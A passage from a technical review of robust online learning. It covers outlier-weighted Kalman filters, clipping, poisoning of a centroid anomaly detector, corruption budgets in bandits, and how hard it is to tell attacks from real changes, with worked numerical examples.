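With w = 1 this is the Kalman filter, and with w = 0 the reading changes neither the estimate nor P. The weight depends on the prediction made before the update, so the filter computes it only once.

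Duran-Martin and colleagues consider three weighting functions, each with one constant c:

- Inverse multi-quadratic weighting sets W² = 1/(1 + e²/c²), which declines smoothly as the error grows.
- Mahalanobis weighting uses e²/R instead of e², so c counts standard deviations of the reading noise. This puts sensors with different noise levels on a common scale.
- Threshold weighting sets W = 1 if e²/R is at most c, and W = 0 otherwise.

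With P = 20, R = 100 and an error of 100 as before, inverse multi-quadratic weighting with c = 20 gives W² = 1/(1 + 25) = 1/26, which raises the effective noise variance to 2,600. The gain is 20/2,620, so the estimate moves by about 0.8 instead of 16.7. P falls only to 19.8 because the reading gets so little weight.

### What the robustness theorem guarantees

Duran-Martin and colleagues prove that the posterior influence function is bounded if W has a finite upper limit and W² times the size of the reading does too. The first condition limits how much certainty one reading can add, and the second limits how far it can move the estimate. All three weighting functions satisfy both conditions. For the inverse multi-quadratic, W² times the size of the error never exceeds c/2. The theorem also covers the extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear models by linearising them at each step.

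In the single-level case, the largest possible shift under inverse multi-quadratic weighting is

Pc/(2√(R(P+R))),

which is 1.8 in the example. The reading that causes it is only 22 away from the prediction. A reading 1,000 away moves the estimate by just 0.08. At an error of 22, an ordinary Kalman filter would move by 3.7, so the weighting only halves the effect of the most harmful reading.

This limit depends on P and grows as the square root of P when P is large. If windup or a burst of covariance inflation has raised P to 2,000, a single reading can move the estimate by 44. Updates with bounded influence therefore still need the remedies that keep P bounded.

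### When the surprise is a real change

Suppose instead that the level really has jumped by 100. If we leave out reading noise and process noise, the Kalman filter takes 5 readings to halve its error and 95 to come within 5 of the new level. WoLF, with c = 20, takes about 70 and 215 because it gives little weight to readings far from its old estimate, even when they are correct.

Process noise helps WoLF considerably. The filter adds Q to P at every step, while low-weight readings hardly reduce P, so P rises and the gain recovers. With Q = 3.33, the Kalman filter's P stays at 20 before each reading, and the filter needs 4 readings to halve the error and 17 to come within 5. Under WoLF, P climbs to 61, and the filter needs 23 readings to halve the error and 38 to come within 5. The delay also depends on the size of the jump. After a jump of 1,000, the Kalman filter needs 30 readings to come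 within 5, and WoLF needs roughly 350.

The higher P also has a drawback, because at P = 61 one outlier can cause a shift of up to 4.8 instead of 1.8. Duran-Martin and colleagues say their method is limited by not being robust to outliers in the state process, meaning sudden jumps in the tracked quantity itself. Later methods, such as the one in *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026), combine such weights with explicit tracking of changes.

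### Rules that cap extreme errors and rules that ignore them

Huber's loss is quadratic for errors up to a constant c and linear beyond it, so its slope equals the error up to c and stays at c for larger errors. A filter can either weight each reading by ψ(e)/e, where ψ is that slope, as *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* describes, or clip the error to the range from −c to c and then apply the usual gain. With clipping at 20 and a gain of 1/6, a reading that is 100 too high and one that is 10,000 too high both move the estimate by 3.3.

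Huber's loss limits the influence of extreme errors but never reduces it to zero. The same is true of absolute error and every other convex loss with a limited slope, because the slope of a convex loss cannot decrease as the error grows. A Student-t noise model has heavier tails than a normal distribution, so the influence of a reading rises with the error at first and then falls back towards zero. According to *Robust and Trend Following Student's t Kalman Smoothers* (2013), this property, called re-descending influence, guarantees that outliers affect the estimate less than under any convex loss.

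Inverse multi-quadratic weighting is closely related to the Student-t noise model, in which each reading has its own randomly drawn noise variance. Duran-Martin and colleagues show that the Mahalanobis version of their weight corresponds to the most probable noise level for the reading if the filter ignores the uncertainty P of its own estimate. Ignoring P reduces the computation, but the filter then treats a large error as noise even when its estimate is poor. Suppose a new learner has P = 10,000 and its first reading is 300 away from its estimate, or three standard deviations. With R = 100, a Kalman filter moves the estimate by 297, while WoLF with c = 20 moves it by 92.

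The effect of heavy tails depends on whether they are in the measurement noise or the process noise. *Robust and Trend-following Kalman Smoothers using Student's t* (Aravkin, Burke and Pillonetto, 2010) presents two smoothers, which estimate past states using later readings as well. The first uses Student-t measurement noise and Gaussian process noise, and it resisted outliers even when they made up half of the data or more. The second uses Gaussian measurement noise and Student-t process noise, which lets it follow sudden changes. Choosing between them means deciding in advance whether to treat a large surprise as a bad reading or a real change, so the attribution problem remains. *Variational Robust Kalman Filters* (2025) adds a probabilistic rule for switching between a robust and an adaptive filter when outliers occur together with changing noise levels.

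A filter can reject any reading whose error exceeds a threshold. Duran-Martin and colleagues compare the error with the reading noise R alone, so the threshold doesn't widen as P grows. With a threshold of three standard deviations, here 30, the filter rejects every reading after a real jump of 100, and P grows as if no data were arriving. P reaches 687 after 200 rejections, and the next reading within the threshold is then applied with a gain of 0.87, even if it is false. A threshold based on P + R would let the filter recover after about 300 readings.

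The table compares the rules for P = 20 before the first reading, R = 100 and Q = 3.33. The last column leaves out reading noise.

| Rule | Shift at an error of 100 | Shift at an error of 1,000 | Largest possible shift | Readings to come within 5 after a real jump of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 16.7 | 167 | unlimited | 17 |
| Huber, error clipped at 20 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 32 |
| Inverse multi-quadratic, c = 20 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 1.8 | 38 |
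| Rejection beyond 30 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | never |

Rejection is the safest rule against obvious outliers, but of the three robust rules it is the most vulnerable to a reading just inside the threshold. Huber clipping recovers from the jump somewhat sooner than inverse multi-quadratic weighting, but every extreme outlier has the maximum effect the cap allows.

### Experiments with WoLF

Duran-Martin and colleagues tested WoLF on three problems and compared it with older robust filters, two of which run an iterative optimisation for every reading. The first, a Bernoulli filter that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates whether a reading is an outlier and rejects it if so. The second, an inverse-Wishart filter from Agamennoni and colleagues in 2012, re-estimates the noise variance instead.

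The first problem was to track an object moving in two dimensions, in 500 simulated runs of 1,000 steps each. In one version, the readings had very heavy-tailed Student-t noise. Both WoLF variants (inverse multi-quadratic and threshold) followed the object more closely than the other filters, and the two older robust filters did about as badly as the Kalman filter. In the other version, 5 percent of the readings were centred on twice the true position. Both WoLF variants and the Bernoulli filter coped with these readings, but the inverse-Wishart filter did not.

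WoLF took as long as the Kalman filter in both versions. The Bernoulli filter took 2.0 times as long in the first version and 3.7 times as long in the second, and the inverse-Wishart filter took 1.2 and 5.3 times as long. In the second version, threshold weighting produced unusually large errors in some runs. Duran-Martin and colleagues attribute these errors to false positives, which occurred at a rate of about 7 percent in their example.

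The second problem was the Lorenz96 model, a chaotic system used as a stand-in for the atmosphere. It had 100 state variables, and each reading had a 0.1 percent chance of being replaced by the value 100, so about one step in ten contained an outlier. The baseline was an ensemble Kalman filter, which represents its uncertainty with a set of simulated states, here 1,000. With the best choice of c, a Huber-clipped version and a WoLF version with hard thresholds performed almost identically. The WoLF versions were less sensitive to a poor choice of c, because a clipped outlier still enters the update at size c.

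In the third problem, the filters trained small neural networks online on nine public regression datasets. Each network had one hidden layer of 20 units and between 141 and 401 parameters. The experimenters replaced 10 percent of the labels with random values between −50 and 50. The results below are for Kin8nm, a dataset of 8,192 examples, and are relative to WoLF with inverse multi-quadratic weighting.

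| Method | Typical error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman filter | 3 times as high | similar |
| Online gradient descent with Adam | 2 times as high | 40 percent faster |
| Inverse-Wishart filter | similar | 6 times as long |
| Bernoulli filter | similar | 12 times as long |

The ranking didn't depend on knowing the exact outlier rate. With settings chosen at a 10 percent rate, the robust methods' errors also rose more slowly than those of the other two methods as the rate went up to 45 percent.

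These experiments are good evidence that WoLF handles random, mostly conspicuous outliers with little downside. They are weaker evidence about how well it tracks real change, because the networks in the third problem had fixed target parameters and no process noise. In a supplementary experiment, a network learned a curve from inputs in increasing order, which made the data drift gradually, and 5 percent of the readings were outliers. WoLF and the inverse-Wishart filter had the lowest errors. All methods did worse at the start of the curve, where they had too little data to tell outliers from valid readings. The experimenters also tuned each method on the first run of each experiment, which had the same kind of corruption as the test.

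### Gradient clipping

Gradient methods have no P or R, but they can limit each step. Gradient clipping rescales any gradient longer than a limit G to length G and leaves shorter ones unchanged. With step size μ, one observation can move the parameters by at most μG. For a single level with squared error, the gradient is proportional to the prediction error, so clipping has the same effect as Huber's loss. Fukushima and colleagues' rule of dropping large updates corresponds to rejection.

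Clipping also protects the running average v in Adam and AMSGrad if the learner clips the gradient before updating v. If the learner clips the corrupted gradient of 10,000 from the AMSGrad example to 10, v rises to 1.1 instead of about 100,000, so AMSGrad's permanent maximum does little harm.

Clipping gradients does not protect a learner from corruption that stays below the limit. If 30 percent of the readings in the tank are 10 too high, clipping errors at 20 changes almost nothing, and the estimate settles 3 too high because the corrupted readings all push it in the same direction. A lower limit would reduce the bias, but it would also slow the response to real changes.

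### Why a bound on one step does not bound many

The posterior influence function measures the effect of changing only the latest reading, with all earlier ones taken as true. A filter can therefore satisfy the robustness theorem at every step and still drift without limit. This happens to WoLF, with the settings in the table, when an attacker controls every reading and always places it 22 above the current estimate. The first reading moves the estimate by 1.8. The low weights let P rise, so later readings move the estimate by about 2.5 each. After 100 readings the estimate is roughly 250 too high, and it keeps rising.

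Enough true readings can counteract such a drift. Suppose a learner clips errors at 20 and receives a share p of false readings, each at least 20 above its current estimate. The upward and downward pushes balance when the estimate is 20p/(1−p) too high, which is 2.2 when 10 percent of readings are false and 13 when 40 percent are. They cannot balance when half or more are false. With 60 percent false readings and a step size of 0.05, the estimate rises indefinitely, by an average of 0.2 per reading.

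Re-descending rules can fail at a lower share of corrupted readings once the estimate is far from the truth, because they give little weight to true readings. If a burst of corruption has moved WoLF's estimate by 100, each true reading pulls it back by only 0.8, while a well-placed false one pushes it 1.8 further away. With P held at 20, an attacker who controls 30 percent of the readings can keep the estimate moving away from the truth. Under clipping, true readings far from the estimate still pull it back by the full capped amount. A re-descending rule is better against isolated extreme outliers, but it can be worse after sustained corruption.

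One way to limit the sum is to shrink the steps over time. In *Outlier Robust Online Learning*, Feng, Xu and Mannor (2017) compute a robust estimate from each small batch of data and move the running estimate towards it. At batch t they move it a distance of 2/(at), where a is a constant, however far away the batch estimate lies. The running estimate approximates the geometric median of the batch estimates, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. If more than 60 percent of the batch estimates lie within a distance r of the truth, their geometric median lies within 1.34r of it. The guarantee fails when half or more of the batches are bad, and a single batch with over 50 percent outliers can defeat any robust procedure applied to it.

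The shrinking steps make this method unsuitable for a changing process. With a = 1, the estimate can move by only 0.002 at batch 1,000, and it would need about 147,000 further batches to follow a change of 10. A learner that tracks changes needs steps that don't shrink to zero, but then corrupted steps can keep adding up.

Barik, Krishna and Tan (2024), in *LEARN*, bound the effect of corrupted rounds on a gradient method that can track change. They multiply the gradient of the original loss f by exp(−f/a)/(b + exp(−f/a)), where a and b are positive constants, so very large losses have almost no effect on the update. They measure dynamic regret over the uncorrupted rounds, which is the learner's total loss minus that of a comparison sequence that may change over time. For strongly convex losses and parameters confined to a bounded set, they prove that this regret grows at most in proportion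 to √(VT) + k, where T is the number of rounds, V is the total distance that the best parameters move, and k is the number of corrupted rounds. The learner does not need to know k.

Another of their bounds, on regret measured in the modified loss, contains the factor 1 + b·exp(B/a), where B is the largest loss allowed. This factor is the inverse of the smallest multiplier an allowed loss can receive. With b = 1 and B = 10a, it is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak if the learner may have to recover from large genuine surprises.

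The term k appears because each corrupted round can still do a limited amount of damage. Barik and colleagues note that no algorithm can avoid this linear dependence on k. If one round in a hundred is corrupted, k grows in proportion to T, so the bound on the average loss per round doesn't shrink to zero however long the learner runs.

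## Worst-case theorems: what an adversary can force

Limiting the effect of one reading does not determine how many readings an attacker needs. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked this out for a simple detector of unusual network traffic. The detector keeps the centre c of the data it has accepted and raises an alarm when a new point lies farther than a fixed radius from c. It updates c with every point inside the radius and discards the rest. An attacker wants it to accept a particular point A outside the radius, such as a web request that exploits a server, and sends chosen points to drag the centre towards A, which is known as poisoning. The attacker knows the rule and the current centre but cannot alter or delete anyone else's data.

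### How many points an attack needs

The most effective point to send lies on the edge of the radius, in the direction of A. The detector would discard anything farther out, and anything nearer would move the centre less. If the detector starts with n clean points and keeps everything it accepts, the i-th attack point has a weight of 1/(n+i), so it moves the centre by that fraction of a radius. After i attack points, the displacement in radii is

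D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The logarithm is the area under 1/x between n and n+i, which is larger than the sum. Solving for i gives i ≥ n(e^D − 1), so the number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph first proved this exponential growth for this detector in 2006.

A detector that never forgets adapts more and more slowly as its data accumulate, so Kloft and Laskov also analysed a fixed window of n points. In the simplest version, each new point enters with weight 1/n and the weights of all older points are multiplied by 1 − 1/n, which is exponential smoothing with λ = 1 − 1/n. Each attack point then moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, so the displacement after i attack points is exactly i/n radii. The table shows the case n = 100.

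| Displacement in radii | Attack points needed with unlimited memory | Attack points needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 172 | 100 |
| 2 | 639 | 200 |
| 5 | 14,741 | 500 |

Unlimited memory therefore protects well against distant targets but hardly at all against near ones. It also makes the detector slow to follow legitimate changes, because both formulas hold regardless of who sends the points. If legitimate traffic gradually drifts by five radii, the detector with unlimited memory needs at least 14,741 points to follow it.

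Other rules for choosing which old point to drop don't help the detector much. Dropping a random point gives the same displacement on average. Kloft and Laskov simulated an attack on a detector that drops the new point's nearest neighbour to keep the stored data diverse. With a window of 100 and 500 attack points, the displacement still grew linearly, and in high-dimensional data it grew faster than i/n.

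### An attacker who supplies a share of the data

These results assume that the attacker sends all the data. In practice, clean points keep arriving and pull the centre back. Suppose each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and otherwise from a clean distribution around the original centre. An attack point moves the centre forward by 1/n, and a clean point moves it back by D/n on average. The expected change per point is

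(ν − (1−ν)D)/n,

which reaches zero at D = ν/(1−ν). This is the same ratio that limits a clipped estimate when a fixed share of its readings is false. An attacker with 5 percent of the data can move the centre by 0.053 radii on average, one with 20 percent by 0.25, and one with half the data by a full radius. The window length drops out of this ceiling. It affects how quickly the centre gets there and how much it fluctuates on the way.

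The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every clean point. Once the centre has moved, some clean points fall outside the radius and no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard: if the detector rejects more than a fraction α of clean points, the operator restores a safe earlier state. The ceiling then becomes

(ν + α(1−ν)) / ((1−ν)(1−α)).

With ν at 5 percent and α at 0.5 percent, this is 0.058 instead of 0.053. The proof requires the clean data to be symmetric along the direction of the attack. The operator must also estimate how often the detector rejects clean points. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until that estimate is reliable.

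A real shift in legitimate traffic also increases the number of false alarms. This safeguard would then restore an earlier state or stop the updates just when the detector needs to adapt.

### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 web requests drawn from ten days of traffic at a German research institute. They took 69 attack instances, covering 20 exploits, from Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. In the first test, the attacker had full control and the detector used the nearest-neighbour rule with a window of 250 points. The attacks succeeded once the number of poisoned points reached between 2 and 35 percent of the window size. The attacker progressed about half as fast as i/n, partly because real requests cannot take every position that the theory allows.

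Next they calculated what share of the traffic an attacker would need for each exploit. The exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary, which gives critical shares of 5.5 to 15.2 percent. Simulated attacks agreed with these figures. Attacks on the nearest exploit succeeded with 6 percent of the traffic but failed with 4.5 percent, while the farthest took more than 14 percent and succeeded with 16 percent.

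This is good evidence for the ceiling, but it also shows that real attacks may only have to cover a short distance. At 0.18 radii, unlimited memory increases the effort an attack requires by only about a tenth. The difficulty of obtaining a 5 percent share depends on the site, and Kloft and Laskov expect the limit to matter most for highly visible sites.

The ceiling also assumes that attack points are mixed randomly into the clean data. An attacker who can choose the timing can move the centre much further. Ten thousand attack points spread evenly over a million move it by about 0.01 radii. If the same 10,000 arrive in one block with no clean points among them, they move it by 100 radii at n = 100.

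Attackers can also avoid conspicuous points. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) studied slow poisoning of an anomaly detector for backbone network traffic. The attacker increased the volume of false traffic by a fixed percentage each week. At 5 or 15 percent, the detector missed significantly more attacks within a few weeks. At 1 or 2 percent, the same effect took many weeks but was harder to notice.

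### What adaptive forgetting adds to the attack

Kloft and Laskov did not analyse windows that change with surprise. The figures below come from extending their recursion to that case, not from a published theorem. Suppose a surprising point shortens the window from 100 points to 20. Attack points lie one radius from the centre, so they are the most surprising points that the detector still accepts. Each one now moves the centre by 0.05 radii instead of 0.01, so moving it five radii takes 100 attack points instead of 500.

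If the attacker supplies only a share of the data, the result depends on which points get the short window. When the window stays at 20 for all points, the ceiling remains ν/(1−ν), and the centre approaches it five times as fast but also fluctuates more. At ν = 5 percent, Kloft and Laskov's limit on the long-run standard deviation of the displacement rises from about 0.07 to 0.17 radii. This is more than three times the ceiling, so the centre may reach a nearby target by chance.

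When only surprising points get the short window, the attacker's points move the centre with weight 1/20, while clean points pull it back with weight 1/100. The ceiling rises to 5ν/(1−ν), which is 0.26 radii when ν is 5 percent. For the web exploits, the critical shares fall from 5.5–15.2 percent to 1.1–3.5 percent. This is the worst case because it assumes that no clean point ever counts as surprising. Clean points on the far side of a displaced centre would also get extra weight and pull it back harder.

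### Dynamic regret and the corruption budget

A second group of theorems measures the learner's total loss instead of the position of its estimate. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses parameters x_t and then incurs a loss f_t(x_t). Its dynamic regret is

Σ f_t(x_t) − Σ f_t(u_t),

where u_1, …, u_T is the changing comparison sequence. The more this sequence moves, the harder it is to match. A common measure of the movement is the path length P, the sum of the distances between successive u_t. If the sequence never changes, the quantity is called static regret. When regret grows more slowly than T, the average excess loss per round shrinks towards zero.

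*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced a corruption budget to describe the adversary. It studies bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among K options, or arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Each arm's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary sees them before the learner does and may alter them. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, and the budget C limits the sum over all rounds. With C = 1,000, the adversary can turn 1,000 rewards from 1 to 0, or shift 10,000 rewards by 0.1.

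In click fraud, for example, bots run searches that bring up a certain advertisement and then don't click on it. The learner therefore underestimates how often users click on the advertisement and shows a competitor's instead.

Unlike the fixed share ν, the budget lets the adversary choose when to corrupt the feedback, and the start is often the best time. A standard algorithm tries all arms in turn and permanently drops any arm whose average reward is clearly below the best one's. To separate two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ, it needs on the order of ln(T)/Δ² tries of each, or about 1,400 for Δ = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000 rounds. An adversary who corrupts only these early rounds can make the algorithm drop the better arm and lose 0.1 per round for the rest of the run, nearly 100,000 in total.

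Lykouris and colleagues avoid this by running several copies of the algorithm in parallel and assigning each round to one of them at random. A copy that receives one round in C is exposed to only about one unit of corruption on average, so it is reliable, but it learns slowly. Other copies receive more rounds and learn faster, but are more likely to err. When a slow copy rejects an arm, all the faster ones drop it too, which corrects their mistakes. Because the copies cover a range of corruption levels, the learner doesn't have to know C. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most the sum of (KC + log T)/Δ over the inferior arms, where Δ is each arm's distance from the best.

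They also prove that a learner can keep near-optimal, logarithmic regret on clean data only if its regret under corruption grows linearly with C. Such a learner can try an arm that looks inferior only a few times. An adversary can corrupt the feedback from those few tries, leaving the learner with too little evidence to notice its mistake. A learner that explored more could notice sooner, but it would have higher regret when nobody attacks.

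Gupta, Koren and Talwar developed a second approach to corrupted bandits in 2019. Other researchers extended both approaches to reinforcement learning, where the learner's actions also influence the situations it faces next, but the resulting bounds contained a term in C², so they guaranteed nothing once C exceeded √T. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) reduced the bound to √T + C, ignoring other factors, for problems with a finite number of states and actions. Its method runs several algorithms that each assume a different amount of corruption and uses a test to eliminate those that assume too little. With T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, the bound is about 2,000, out of a possible loss of a million.

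### When forgetting repairs old corruption

Wei and colleagues also give an example in which a learner that never forgets does much worse than this. The learner chooses an input, and its reward is that input times an unknown parameter. The true parameter is 1, but for the first C rounds the adversary generates rewards as if the parameter were −1. The available inputs are 1 and −1 in these rounds, and ε and −ε afterwards, where ε is small.

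Each corrupted round adds one unit of false information, whereas each later round adds only ε² of true information. The least-squares estimate therefore has the wrong sign for C/ε² rounds, and the learner loses 2ε in each. If ε is √(C/T), the error lasts for nearly the whole run, and the total loss is about 2√(CT), or 63,000 in the example with a million rounds. Widening the learner's stated uncertainty doesn't help, because the estimate still has the wrong sign and the learner still chooses the wrong input.

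A forgetting factor would help here. At λ = 0.99, the false information never exceeds 100 units and starts to decay as soon as the corruption stops, while the true information builds up to 0.1 units. The sign is right again after about 690 rounds, compared with a million without forgetting. But the example contains no noise, and with noisy rewards and inputs this weak, an effective memory of 100 rounds might be too short to determine the sign.

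### Filtering out k extreme gradients

A budget that adds up the size of all changes is of little use against unlimited outliers, since a single one can exceed it. van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, therefore count corrupted rounds. At most k rounds are outliers of any size, and the regret includes only the remaining rounds, measured against the best fixed parameters. They place a filter in front of an ordinary gradient method:

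1. Keep a list of the k+1 largest gradient lengths seen so far, including the current one.
2. Pass the current round to the learner if its gradient is at most twice the smallest entry on the list.
3. Otherwise ignore the round.

Since there are at most k outliers, at least one of the k+1 entries is genuine. The smallest entry therefore never exceeds G, the length of the longest genuine gradient, so the learner never receives a gradient longer than 2G. The filter drops some genuine rounds, but the smallest entry at least doubles each time the filter drops k+1 rounds. The losses from dropped rounds therefore form a geometric series whose sum doesn't grow with T.

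For online gradient descent on a set of diameter D, the regret is at most

2DG(√T + 2k + √k + 2).

With 100 outliers in 10,000 rounds, the bound is 624DG, or 6 percent of DG per round. With 1,000 outliers, it rises to 43 percent of DG per round, which guarantees little.

The filter needs a correct upper limit, k, on the number of outliers. Suppose k = 2, all genuine gradients have length 1, and the outliers have length 1,000. After at least three genuine rounds, the filter drops the first two outliers. A third outlier fills the last place on the list, which raises the smallest entry to 1,000. The filter then lets through this outlier and all later ones of that size.

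The same mechanism lets the learner follow a real change. If all genuine gradients become ten times as long, the filter drops k rounds and then accepts gradients of the new length, whereas a fixed threshold would reject them forever. Protecting against k outliers therefore delays the learner's response to such a change by k rounds.

Van Erven and colleagues prove, without using extreme values, that the linear dependence on k is unavoidable. Every gradient has length G, and in the first k rounds its sign is positive or negative with equal probability. Afterwards the adversary declares all rounds with one of the two signs to be outliers. In the remaining rounds, about k/2 of them, the loss is lowest at the same end of the allowed range. Parameters fixed at that end gain DG/2 in each of these rounds, while a learner that could not foresee the signs gains nothing on average, so the regret is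 at least DGk/4.

The extra regret depends less on the number of outliers if the definition of an outlier leaves the adversary no choice. When gradients are independent draws from one distribution and the outliers are the longest ones, for example the top 1 percent, a second filter keeps the extra regret to about √(T log T), even if the number of outliers grows in proportion to T. The result does not extend to a drifting process, where the longest gradients may be the first sign of a change.

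### Discounting and heavy-tailed noise

Two lines of work from 2026 improve the guarantees for learners that track change, though neither covers deliberate corruption. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction*, start from the fact that methods which fit all past data equally can have regret proportional to T even when the environment changes mildly. They use an exact identity to convert bounds on discounted regret, in which a round of age j counts with weight β^j, into bounds on dynamic regret. β is a forgetting factor. For linear regression with d inputs, the two terms that determine the best choice of β are

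β/(1−β) × V + (1−β)/(2β) × d × Σy²,

where V measures how much the comparison sequence changes, in terms of the losses on recent data, and y are the labels. At β = 0.95, the two factors in β are 19 and 0.026. At 0.99 they are 99 and 0.005. A longer memory thus makes each change more expensive and each ordinary round cheaper. Running several discount factors side by side and combining them achieves the best possible rate without knowing V.

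The squared labels make this guarantee very sensitive to outliers. With one input and β = 0.95, a single false label of 1,000 adds about 26,000 to the second term. Another term, which contains the largest squared label, grows by 500,000 times a logarithm. The actual regret may be much smaller, but the theorem no longer rules out very large regret. Xie and colleagues also use their identity to prove that Adam converges for more combinations of its two forgetting factors than earlier proofs covered. Those results assume bounded gradients, so they don't apply to arbitrarily large corrupted gradients either.

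Large errors are much less of a problem if they cancel out on average. Aggarwal (2026), in *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, considers gradients with noise so extreme that its variance may be infinite. The noise has mean zero given the past, and only its p-th moment is limited, by σ^p for some p between 1 and 2. With Λ = 1 + P/D, the best possible expected regret is, up to constants,

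GD√(TΛ) + σD T^(1/p) Λ^((p−1)/p),

or GDT if that is smaller. For p = 1.5 and a million rounds, the noise term is 10,000σD if the comparison sequence is fixed, and 20,000σD if Λ is 8. Both terms grow more slowly than T, so the average loss from noise still shrinks to zero.

The method that achieves this runs AdaGrad without clipping gradients. AdaGrad divides each step by the square root of the sum of all squared gradients so far, so a huge gradient cannot cause a huge step, but it makes all later steps smaller, as in AMSGrad. Aggarwal limits this effect by restarting the learner regularly. The algorithm runs many copies in parallel, with restart intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and weights them by their performance.

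The proof that no method can do better also shows how robust filters can fail. In its worst case, most gradients carry no information about the current direction of the loss, and an informative one appears on average once every two blocks. Because the gradients must be correct on average, the rare informative ones have to be very large, so a filter that removed extreme values would discard the only useful feedback.

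Corruption differs from this noise in its bias, not its size. Even moderate false readings violate the zero-mean condition if they all err in the same direction, and a learner that follows the average then has a constant excess loss in every round.

Low total regret over the whole run can also hide a period of high regret. A follow-up paper, *Parameter-Free Interval-Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Aggarwal, 2026), proves a similar bound for every time window fixed in advance, replacing T with the window's length and adding a term of order log²T to Λ. This is closer to what an operator needs to know about a short disturbance, but the noise must again be unbiased.

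### Corruption as a special case of drift

Formally, a corrupted round is a change in the process that is reversed immediately afterward. A corruption budget of C therefore allows a total variation of at most 2C, so any method that can track that much variation can also handle the corruption. But Wei and colleagues point out that this approach gives a weaker bound of √T + C^(1/3)T^(2/3), ignoring constants. For T = 1,000,000 rounds and C = 1,000, that is 101,000, about 50 times their direct bound of 2,000.

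A learner that restarts every L rounds shows where the difference comes from. Noise adds about √L to the regret in each block, or T/√L over all T/L blocks. If the process varies by a total of B, old data within a block can mislead the learner for up to L rounds per unit of variation, which adds at most LB. The sum is smallest at about L = (T/B)^(2/3), where both parts equal B^(1/3)T^(2/3). With the numbers above, the learner would restart every 100 rounds, and relearning the same values would add about 100,000 to its regret.

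Restarting that often makes sense if changes last, because a learner that ignores a lasting change does worse in every later round. A corrupted round can do harm only once if the learner ignores it. A learner that knows the underlying process is constant can keep all the data and lose about C to the corruption. The worse bound comes from preparing for lasting changes that never happen.

### When an attack and a real change produce the same data

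When a single reading is surprising, the learner may be able to use prior rates or the next reading to tell whether it was an outlier or a changepoint. An attacker who corrupts a longer stretch of readings can make both useless. Suppose the tank readings are 0, then 100 for L rounds, then 0 again. The water level may have risen and fallen, or it may have stayed at 0 while the attacker altered L readings. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it makes the same estimates.

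As with a single reading, the learner's errors in the two cases add up to at least 100 in every round. Over L rounds the sum is at least 100L, so at least one of the two totals is 50L or more. This holds for any learner, however much computation it uses. Randomising the estimate doesn't help, because the same bound holds for the expected totals.

The table shows how a waiting rule distributes error. Each entry is a total error, without noise. When the readings change, the learner keeps its old level for W rounds and then adopts the new one. It does this both at the start of the stretch and when the readings return to 0.

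| Waiting time W | Attack, L = 5 | Real change, L = 5 | Attack, L = 50 | Real change, L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 500 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 5,000 |

Waiting 10 rounds completely defeats short attacks but doesn't help against the long one, because the learner both adopts and abandons the false level 10 rounds late. An attacker who knows the wait W only needs to continue for more than W rounds.

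The same rule works well against corruption that arrives at random. If each reading has a 10 percent chance of being false, the chance that a given run of five readings is entirely false is 1 in 100,000. This is why guarantees can be much stronger when a fixed share of readings is corrupted at random than when an attacker has a corruption budget and can use it all at once.

The argument also limits any combined guarantee for drift and corruption. If a learner tracks real changes well, a long attack can force its total error to nearly the total amount by which the attacker alters the readings. Suppose the learner's total error over a real rise and fall never exceeds 10,000, however long it lasts. An attack of 1,000 rounds that alters the readings by 100,000 in total must then cause a total error of at least 100,000 − 10,000 = 90,000, or 90 percent of the alteration.

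The bound of Barik and colleagues, √(VT) + k, is consistent with this. The movement V of the best parameters accounts for the loss if the change was real, and the number k of corrupted rounds accounts for it if the change was an attack. The bound holds in both cases, but the learner's data don't show which term applies.

Corruption can be undetectable even when it is spread out rather than in one block. In an example by van Erven and colleagues, the gradient is +G in a fraction ε of rounds, −G in another fraction ε, and zero otherwise. The false gradients could be either the positive or the negative ones, and the best parameters in the two cases lie at opposite ends of a range of width D. Whatever the learner chooses, its average excess losses in the two cases add up to DGε/(1−ε). At ε = 10 percent, its average excess loss is at least 5.6 percent of DG per round in one of the cases, and more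 data of the same kind doesn't reduce this.

A trusted second source lets the learner tell a real change from corrupted readings. If the tank's operator measures the level by hand every 20 rounds, a learner that moves halfway to the new readings and waits for the next measurement loses at most 1,000 before it knows which has happened. It may face the same uncertainty once more when the readings return to their old level, but the loss no longer grows with the time the readings spend at the new level.

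## Simulations and human experiments that mix outliers with real changes

Random outliers are easier to handle than a long attack because the next reading usually returns to the old level. Simulations can measure how much this helps a learner, but only if outliers and lasting changes occur in the same stream. Otherwise, a learner could pass the test by ignoring every surprise when there are only outliers, or by following every surprise when there are only lasting changes.

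### Waiting one reading before forgetting

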